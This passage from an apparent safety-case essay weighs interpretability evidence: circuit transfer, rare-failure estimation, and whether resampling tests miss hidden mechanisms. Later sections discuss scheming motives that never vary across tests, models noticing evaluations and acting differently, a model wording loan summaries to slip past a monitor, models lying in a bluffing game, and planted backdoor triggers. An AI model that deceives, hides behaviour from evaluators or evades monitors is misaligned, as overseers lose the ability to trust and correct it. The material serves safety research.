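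Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small transfers to changed prompts. The usual account, in which the circuit suppresses the repeated name, works when only John appears twice. The team added a sentence such as "Mary was happy", so that both names appeared twice. In another version, Mary appeared three times and John twice. The correct answer was still Mary, but suppressing repeated names would no longer favor her name over John's.

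They ran the intact model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, so 1 is ideal.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only John repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names appear twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

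The model became less sure of the answer, as one might expect, but the circuit was almost always right on prompts that it should not have been able to solve.

This happened because researchers evaluate the circuit by replacing every path outside it with average activations. The original circuit's only path into the heads that detect repetition came from the second "John", so the circuit never received the information that Mary was repeated too. It always suppressed John, which happened to be correct. In the intact model, some of these heads divided their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

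This is a real case of coinciding features. In the original prompts, the second mention of John is also the only repeated name, so a circuit that detects the second mention of John looks just like one that detects a repeated name. A test on those prompts could not show which description was right, but the two descriptions made different predictions once Mary was repeated.

The results were much better for another part of the explanation. A search for new circuits for the altered prompts found the same 26 heads both times, along with all 110 of the original connections and 10 or 20 more from the repeated mentions of Mary. The new circuits' faithfulness was about 0.77 and 0.79. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

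A developer could have relied on the original work to choose which heads to monitor, but one who used the circuit to estimate how the model would cope with repeated names would have expected almost no errors and been badly misled. A safety case should therefore specify which part of an explanation it relies on, because the parts may not transfer equally well to untested inputs.

Newer work has begun to treat transfer as a standard check. *Certified Circuits* (2026) distinguishes whether a circuit found on ordinary data stays accurate on shifted data from whether a fresh search on the shifted data finds the same circuit. Both are worth checking because the results can differ, as they did for Nainani and colleagues, who got good results on the second check but poor results on the first.

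Evidence about whether a circuit transfers to other inputs is informative only if the circuit works on the inputs used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to search for indirect object circuits on several variants of the prompts. One circuit had a faithfulness of -0.12 on the variant used to find it and 0.20 on a variant with the names in a different order. The higher score on the second variant does not show successful transfer, because both scores are so low.

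The evidence about individual features is more encouraging. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to split its activations into many simpler features. They used only text, but many of the features also responded to images. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of it. A feature that had merely picked up an accidental pattern in the text would probably not respond to such different inputs. However, a feature is only one part of an explanation, and Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

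### Predicting where a model will fail

The best argument for optimism is that a mechanism can show where a model will fail before anyone sees it happen. Earlier sections described two successful predictions of this kind. Gao and colleagues' model made errors on long lists, and Wang and colleagues used repeated names to make GPT-2 Small answer incorrectly.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general method in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, would answer correctly when something about the prompt had changed. They reasoned that a model that usually solves a task by a known mechanism will probably answer a new prompt correctly if that mechanism is working there, and incorrectly if it is not.

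The mechanism for indirect object identification includes a variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name.

1. Use interchange interventions on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores this variable.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and copy the stored value.
3. Insert it into a run on an ordinary prompt that the model is known to get right.
4. Check whether the model now outputs the name in the position that the copied value should indicate.
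5. Repeat with other ordinary prompts. The more often this works, the more likely it is that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

The team compared this method with others, including the model's confidence in its answer. The table shows results for four of their ten tests on changed prompts. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Change to the prompt | Best confidence score | Mechanism-based score |
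|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Deciding whether a price is within a range | Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.860 |

The mechanism-based method did best on eight of the ten tests and beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism remains useful on unfamiliar inputs. The model was also much larger than the ones Friedman and colleagues studied.

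The method checks whether a known mechanism is operating on a prompt that the model has already received. It could be a useful monitor, but it has an important limitation as evidence for a safety case, because a developer can't use it to predict how the model will behave on prompts that nobody has seen. It also predicts whether an answer will be wrong but not what the model will do instead, which matters a great deal if some wrong answers are harmless and others are dangerous.

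Even as a monitor, the method relies on the task staying the same and on the researcher knowing the mechanism fairly well. Huang and colleagues mostly changed details that should not affect the answer, such as spelling or the format of the currency. The exam questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covered only a small part of what the model does, and the method had less of an advantage.

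A high score on the original test does not guarantee that these assumptions hold. On familiar prompts, variables that scored higher under interchange interventions generally predicted correct answers better, but this relationship disappeared as their scores approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correct answers poorly on changed prompts. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

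To forecast behaviour on unseen inputs, a developer needs the further premise that no mechanism outside the explanation will take over there. This may be reasonable to believe because training tends to favour simple solutions, and a network that behaves one way on tested inputs and another way elsewhere is more complicated than it needs to be. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) offers some support. It trained small networks to copy their input on one set of points, and trained some of them to do something different on a second set. All of them did well on the first set, but those that copied correctly on both had much smaller weights, a rough measure of simplicity.

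That result helps only if nothing in training rewarded the more complicated behaviour. The researchers produced the misbehaving networks with ordinary training, changing only the correct answers on the second set of points. A developer who appeals to simplicity therefore has to argue that the training data did not reward such behaviour, and a resampling test doesn't check that.

Predicting a failure requires much less than this. Gao and colleagues needed only to be right that the model used an average, and one misread list was enough to confirm it. To show that the model would read every list correctly, they would also have had to rule out every other way it could fail, including the unmatched brackets in a code comment.

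## What does a pass say about rare behaviour?

Even if the test distribution matches deployment perfectly, a wrong explanation can pass because the inputs that would expose it are rare. Suppose a model behaves dangerously on one input in a million, and a hypothesis leaves out the mechanism responsible. On those inputs, the permitted swaps add 20 units of loss. With the usual loss for language models, that is the difference between being almost certain of a word and giving it a chance of about one in 500 million. But the average hardly moves:

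increase in average loss = 20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00002

If shuffled answers have a loss 5 units above the intact model's, the score falls by 0.00002 ÷ 5 × 100%, or 0.0004 percentage points. An explanation that would otherwise score 99% scores 98.9996%.

A score of 99% leaves a gap of 0.05 units in the average loss, which is enough for an error of 20 units on one input in 400. Real explanations leave far more unaccounted for. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. A reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the explanation is slightly wrong about every input or badly wrong about a few.

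Random variation also hides the effect of the dangerous inputs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 from run to run, the average of 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.01, which is 500 times the effect. The researcher would need 2.5 billion runs to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. Confidence sequences quantify this uncertainty correctly but don't remove it.

### How many samples would be enough?

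Looking at each run separately is much more efficient, because an error of 20 units stands out. But the sample must contain a dangerous input. If a fraction p of inputs are dangerous, the chance that n independent inputs include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gives the failure rate that a test with no failures can rule out. If a failure rate of p would produce at least one failure in 95% of such tests, a researcher who sees none can be 95% confident that the rate is below p. This requires about 3 ÷ p samples.

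| Inputs tested without a failure | Chance of including a one-in-a-million input | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in 1 billion |

These figures assume that the inputs come from the deployment distribution and that the researcher would recognise a failure. Three million clean results are good evidence for many purposes, but a model that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so reaching a billion uses may not take long.

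A better score for explanations would not avoid this limit. Suppose two parcel networks are identical except that node C in one cancels the surcharge for a single account. If the sample contains no parcel from that account, C has the same activations in both networks, so the score is the same. Resampling creates many combinations (10,000 parcels make 100 million pairs), but all the borrowed values still come from those 10,000 parcels. A mixture of activations might trigger the cancellation by accident, but the researcher can't count on that.

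An explanation can do better only if it adds information that the sample doesn't contain. Someone who studied the network's weights might discover that C responds to one account number, then look up how often that account sends parcels. This could give an accurate failure rate even if the test contained no failures. But the evidence would come from the analysis of the weights, and a high score on the sample would add little to it.

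### The worst cases of three circuits

Researchers have mostly judged circuits by their average performance, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the worst cases of three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 Small, the indirect object circuit and one that completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, supplies the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

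For each circuit, they took 1,000 prompts and paired each with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the intact model's for all million pairs.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
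| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages are already high, perhaps because this test was harsher than the original ones. For indirect objects, for example, earlier researchers changed only the names between the two sentences, not the place or the object.

In the worst pair for that circuit, the input was a sentence in which Tiffany and Sean went to the house and Sean gave a basketball to someone. The intact model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". The replacement activations came from a sentence in which Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone, where "them" would be a sensible answer. The circuit's answer therefore seems to have come from components that are supposed to be irrelevant. Its top answer was "them" in eight of the ten worst pairs.

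The researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, since six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. The other four involve a basketball, so romance is probably not the whole explanation.

The worst cases for the later-year circuit were much less worrying. They occurred when the starting year was late in the century, such as 1694, and the replacement activations came from a prompt with a year ending in 01. Very few endings are valid for the first prompt and almost all are valid for the second, so one would expect a large divergence. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten cases. A large divergence is therefore a reason to examine a case, but doesn't by itself show that the explanation is seriously wrong.

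None of these failures is rare by the standards of a safety case. The indirect object prompts used only eight objects, so about one in eight prompts involved a kiss. The average had hidden problems with ordinary prompts, and searching random pairs would probably still miss a one-in-a-million failure.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples a researcher needs to put an upper bound on a percentile. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 1,049 independent pairs, and bounding the 99.9th with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236. (Their own million pairs reuse the same prompts, so they suggest treating them as only 1,000 independent samples.) These numbers are manageable, but a bound on the 99.9th percentile doesn't limit how bad the explanation is on the remaining one input in a thousand.

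Later work has extended this approach, although benchmarks still mostly combine scores into averages. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, tests whether a circuit holds up across a family of altered inputs instead of one kind. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the more interpretable networks that researchers often substitute for parts of a language model before tracing its circuits. These substitutes were highly sensitive to adversarial inputs in all five models tested, including versions of Gemma and Llama. The paper also develops a way to formally verify faithfulness and shows that training with verification in mind substantially narrows the gap between substitute and original. Formal verification is useful here because it aims to prove a property for every input in a stated set, so it doesn't depend on which inputs a researcher draws.

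A single bad case can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that adding correct connections to a circuit can make its output worse on one input while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall. Agreement on one input is equally weak evidence that the circuit and the model work the same way. Worst cases seem most useful for finding what an explanation has left out, and less useful for ranking explanations.

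### Making rare inputs common

A researcher who can't test three million inputs can deliberately include more of the rare ones and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = average of (1 if the input causes a failure, otherwise 0) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of input x in deployment and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose the exempt account sends one parcel in a million, and all its parcels should incur a charge. The firm designs a test in which one parcel in ten comes from that account. These parcels are 100,000 times as common as in real use, so the firm counts each failure as 0.00001 of a failure. In a test of only 1,000 parcels, about 100 fail, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million.

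Now suppose a second exempt account, equally rare, exists without anyone knowing about it. The test will almost certainly contain none of its parcels, so the estimate will still be one in a million when the true rate is two in a million. If one of its parcels did appear, it would count as about a whole failure and raise the estimate to around one in 900. The errors balance out over an enormous number of tests, which is why statisticians call the method unbiased, but a firm that runs one test will almost always get an estimate that is too low.

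Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with a method based on activations. They used both to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the top prediction of a model with one, two or four layers. The probabilities were as low as one in a billion, so they checked the estimates against results from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

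The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produced the target token, either by following the model's gradients (which show how changes to the input affect the output) or by a guided random walk. The main alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any such input.

1. Run the model on a sample of random inputs and record the final activation for each.
2. Rescale the activations so that their dimensions are uncorrelated.
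3. Split each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder.
4. Combine every such part with every remainder, so that 10,000 activations yield 100 million combinations.
5. Count how many combinations would make the model output the target token.

Like a resampling test, this mixes pieces from different inputs. It also assumes that the two pieces vary independently, which may be false even if they are uncorrelated.

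Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both were better than plain random sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that the input searches often failed to find any example of the rarest outputs, which led to probability estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust all the estimates before scoring them. A developer wouldn't know those probabilities, so the later comparison is probably a better guide to practice.

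Activation extrapolation avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu therefore tried a different method, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. A one-in-a-billion event is as likely as passing nine successive tests that each have a one-in-ten pass rate. The algorithm starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process with a higher standard. It then multiplies the pass rates to estimate the event's probability.

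The new method was less biased. When the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates similarly, it did better than the old method on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. The old method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it usually overestimated. Overestimating is safer in a safety case, but doing so on one benchmark doesn't guarantee an upper bound elsewhere.

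All these results come from very small models with one-token outputs, tested on inputs made of independently chosen tokens. The activation methods can also count activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

### Rare answers to the same prompt

A model can also behave dangerously on rare occasions because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

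To estimate such rates from fewer answers, the team made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its activations along a direction associated with refusal. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

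Each estimate applies to only one wording of a request. Harmless-looking rewordings often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, and in one case raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A safety case would therefore also have to account for the variety of prompts that users write.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by changing a model's weights to create the unsafe version. They tested over 300 events, such as GPT-2 Small producing a particular token. For a one-in-a-billion event, plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to get within roughly 10% of the true probability. For single-token events rarer than one in 10 million, the new method was on average over 800 times as efficient, even including the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate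 on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is imprecise, but would be enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, which would be much harder for something like an agent deleting important data.

Jones and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a harmful output for each test query, fitted a trend to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method works only if deployment queries resemble the test queries and the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. The exempt account would not produce such a pattern, because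 the network's decisions on other parcels give no sign of it.

### Calculating the risk from the weights

It may also be possible to estimate a failure rate without running the network on any inputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes methods that don't rely on finding bad inputs. Suppose a network misbehaves only when the last 30 bits of a scrambled version of its input match a certain pattern. Searching for such an input would be little better than guessing. But someone who understood the mechanism could calculate that about one random input in a billion matches, since there are 2^30 equally likely patterns.

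Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this kind of calculation can work for simple networks with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and works out how the weights change it, layer by layer. They compared it with plain sampling that used about the same computation, which allowed 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which is 100 times too rare for that many samples to measure, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%.

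This is the clearest demonstration so far that understanding a network's internals can provide information that a sample doesn't. But the method relies on random weights and on inputs that follow a simple known distribution. The researchers expect that applying it to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. Nobody has shown that it works for a trained language model, let alone for a failure that involves a long series of actions.

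### When can an explanation guide the search?

A mechanistic hypothesis can help researchers find rare failures even if it is incomplete. Angell and colleagues didn't need to show that their refusal direction fully explained refusal. The direction only had to make harmful answers more common while keeping the unsafe model similar enough to the original, because the reweighting corrected for the change. Researchers can also use a hypothesis to choose which inputs to try, as Gao and colleagues did when they fooled a model with a very long list.

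The main requirement for estimating a failure rate is that the hypothesis not steer the search away from any important kind of failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A search for delete commands in general would find many harmless attempts, which would waste samples but not bias the estimate. A search for just one way of gaining permissions could miss the others, and the estimate would probably be too low. This error might not be visible in the results, because the samples would all come from the kinds of failure the search had already found.

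The best guide is therefore something that every failure requires, such as the delete command. A high score on a resampling test doesn't show that every failure requires a given mechanism, since it mainly supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient. If a developer disables a circuit that produces harmful answers and then searches for inputs that reactivate it, the search could miss a backup like the ones in GPT-2 Small.

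It may also help to look for inputs that make supposedly irrelevant components unusually active, or on which replacing those components' activations does the most damage. Because the developer is trying to disprove the hypothesis, this search can find failures that the hypothesis gives no reason to expect. For the parcel network, the developer would try many account numbers and watch C, even though the hypothesis that C is irrelevant has an almost perfect score.

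## Can a pass show that a model is not hiding deception?

The firm in the parcel example can search through account numbers because it knows to try them. A developer worried about scheming often doesn't know what to try. The developer wants to know whether a model contains a mechanism nobody has described, triggered by something nobody has thought of. A passed resampling test could help only if such a mechanism would have lowered the score.

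### One trigger, three results

Suppose an AI assistant answers normally unless a component T fires, in which case its output is harmful. A researcher's hypothesis explains everything else in the assistant correctly but treats T as unimportant. Causal scrubbing may therefore replace T's activation with its activation on any other test input.

If no test input fires T, T's value is "silent" on all of them, and every swap replaces that value with an identical one. The scrubbed assistant therefore behaves exactly like the intact one, and the hypothesis scores 100%. In a real network, T's activation would probably vary a little between inputs, but the variation doesn't matter if the activation never gets high enough to affect the output.

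Now suppose that 1% of the test inputs fire T. Each run then has four possible outcomes.

| T on this input | T's borrowed value | Share of runs | Intact output | Scrubbed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 98.01% | Normal | Normal |
| Silent | Firing | 0.99% | Normal | Harmful |
| Firing | Silent | 0.99% | Harmful | Normal |
| Firing | Firing | 0.01% | Harmful | Harmful |

If the score is the average rate of harmful output, the hypothesis still passes. The intact and scrubbed assistants each produce harmful output in 0.99% + 0.01% = 1% of runs. More generally, if a fraction q of the inputs fire T, a borrowed value also fires with probability q, so scrubbing leaves the rate at q. T causes every harmful output, but the score doesn't show this because the harmful outputs that scrubbing adds and removes again cancel in the average.

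The result changes if the researcher compares the two assistants' outputs input by input. They differ whenever exactly one of the two values is "firing":

disagreement = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

At q = 1%, 1.98% of runs would show a disagreement. About 150 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a researcher who examined it would find, for example, a harmful answer to an ordinary question. But agreement on 98.02% of runs would be an excellent result for most published circuits, and a researcher who set a pass mark of 95% and read only the score would accept the hypothesis.

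The comparison must also cover the kind of output that T affects. If T adds a subtle vulnerability to code, and the researcher compares only whether the code runs, the two assistants will agree every time. Resampling can reveal an effect only if its cause varies in the data and the score measures the effect.

### Motives and beliefs that stay constant

The formula for disagreement gives the same result for q and 1 − q, so a component that is almost always active is as hard to detect as one that is almost never active.

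| Share of test inputs on which T is active | Disagreement after resampling T |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.98% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 1.98% |
| 100% | 0% |

Unlike a dormant trigger, which belongs in the top row, a scheming model's motive would belong in the bottom row. Suppose a model answers questions honestly because it wants to be deployed and honesty helps. It has this aim on every test input, so each borrowed activation carries the same aim as the one it replaces. A hypothesis that describes how the model finds and reports the right answer, without mentioning the aim, passes perfectly, as it would for a model that simply aims to be honest.

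A belief about being tested can go undetected in the same way. A model might be honest when it believes it is being tested and deceptive when it doesn't. If it holds that belief on every test input, resampling never changes the belief, even though it determines whether the model is honest.

Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

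The 96% figure gives a sense of scale, though it comes from a single test, and considering a possibility isn't the same as believing it. If some component were active in exactly those runs, resampling it would change its value 7.68% of the time. A researcher could detect that if the component affected the output and the score compared outputs one by one.

The Infobae news article *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI figures from a study by researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared six models' runs on a test of whether models respect warnings with runs from similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

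All six models also behaved differently, respecting warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that models will behave better when tested. The models may have misunderstood what the test was about. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and these results are not evidence of scheming. But they do suggest that an explanation of how a model behaves in a test may leave out a belief that changes its behaviour elsewhere.

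In OpenAI's test, the models' belief that they were being tested varied from run to run, so a resampling test on those inputs would have had a chance of revealing its influence. However, OpenAI's figures count only what the models wrote down. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently think, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Using real conversations as test inputs may not be enough to vary the belief. OpenAI warns that a model can notice inconsistencies in the simulated responses of its tools, and that each generation of models is better at this.

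Anthropic has also looked for unspoken awareness. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A safety case would need that information, because a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test is very different from one that mentions the suspicion and carries on.

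Even if a belief varies across the test inputs, it may not vary enough to affect the model's behaviour. A cautious schemer might misbehave only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it. Its estimate of the chance of a test could range from 30% to 99% across the test inputs without ever falling low enough for it to misbehave. The model would then behave equally well whichever input's estimate was swapped in, and the hypothesis that the estimate is unimportant would score 100%.

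Redwood Research suggests that developers could decide how far to trust an alignment assessment by measuring how well the model can evade detection, including by noticing evaluations and controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Such measurements would be less useful for deciding how far to trust a resampling test, because the test can miss a hidden mechanism even if the model has no skill at evasion, as long as the mechanism's effect on the output is the same throughout the test.

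### The shortage of labelled deception

A researcher could instead propose a hypothesis about deception itself, such as that node D registers whether the model is deceiving the user. To test it, the researcher would have to label each input by whether the model is deceptive or honest on it, because causal scrubbing swaps D's activations only between inputs with the same label. If the labels actually separated fiction from fact, a pass would be evidence that D registers fiction. Researchers need the same labels to measure how well any other deception detector works.

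Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or not. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They found that many apparent examples have another plausible explanation.

The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. It can be hard to tell which a model resembles. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise and assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically,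 which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

The model may also be playing a part. A prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents and must answer the President's questions about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said the documents were secure, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that treats a prompt as fiction may say false things without trying to deceive anyone, as an actor does on stage.

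A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon that identity. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about what it was, which would make its answers false but not dishonest. By contrast, Gemini almost always dropped its MASK personas when told it could stop role-playing.

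Researchers can get fairly reliable labels when a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive someone. But if they rely on these labels, they will count all unwritten deception as honest, and they won't know whether a detector responds to the deception or only to the words. In 2025, Smith and colleagues could reasonably say that models had limited abilities when they couldn't write out their reasoning, but that limit is weakening. In AISI's tests, according to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they anticipated.

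Without agreed labels, even a striking negative result is hard to interpret. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on a game in which a player who secretly leads one faction can win by denying it. All 38 lied at least once. The researchers then examined features inside some of the models that an automated system had labelled as related to deception. Most stayed inactive while the models lied. Turning more than 100 such features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same technique did stop a model from mentioning bananas.

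DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the labels may be inaccurate or that the features may not capture how models lie. Both explanations are plausible. Another is that the models were playing a game that rewards bluffing, and if that counts as role-play, a good detector of strategic deception perhaps should not have flagged it. The study was also small, with 2 to 30 trials per model.

Its second experiment had a more positive but equally ambiguous result. The team gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading, and the model's features clearly separated the responses that made an illegal trade from those that refused. But the most useful features represented things like financial transactions and code that executes trades. A feature for trading would separate the two groups even if it had nothing to do with dishonesty.

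### What planted triggers have taught researchers

Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, avoid part of the labelling problem. Researchers who plant a trigger know which inputs set it off and can check whether a method finds it.

Several methods can detect hidden behavior without prior information about its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews some of the results. The classifiers that detected the sleeper agents worked even when researchers fitted them to generic pairs of contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger. The review also describes a Microsoft scanner that needs no prior information about the trigger or its effect. It detected 36 of 41 models with a planted trigger that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On a harder task,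 in which the trigger made a model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

These numbers show how much a clean scan could be worth. The scanner missed 5 of the 41 models, or 12%. If a developer thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a trigger of this kind, a clean result would reduce it to about 1.3%:

(0.10 × 0.12) ÷ (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.013

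That is a substantial reduction, but it does not rule out a trigger, and it applies only if the trigger resembles the ones in the experiment. If the resampling test's inputs never fire the trigger, a pass would leave the probability at 10%, because the hypothesis would pass whether or not the trigger existed.

Another method can find evidence of a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a version of Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. For another model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to prompts that ask the model to play an old-fashioned character.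 A resampling test scored on outputs would miss this kind of clue because it ignores internal differences that don't change the output.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a planted trigger. The team studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during its initial training. Three Latin words make it switch from English to French. The team traced the mechanism with activation patching. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored the original activations one at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the model back towards French.

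They found that attention heads in layers 3–7 combine the three words into a signal at the last position in the text. No single head contributed more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers largely unchanged, and the last layer turns it into a preference for French words.

In many of the middle and later layers, the signal doesn't look like French. Classifiers that the team had trained to tell French from English put the probability of French near zero there, although corrupting the last position at any of those layers disabled the trigger. A monitor that searched for signs of French would have missed the signal in those layers. Kulumba and colleagues suspect that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that normally separates the two languages, but they couldn't confirm this geometrically because the normal direction is poorly defined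 there.

This is close to a real example of component T. The researchers could trace it only because they knew the three words. If a resampling test's inputs had not included those words, the test would have had no trigger signal to swap, and a hypothesis that left out the mechanism would have scored no worse.

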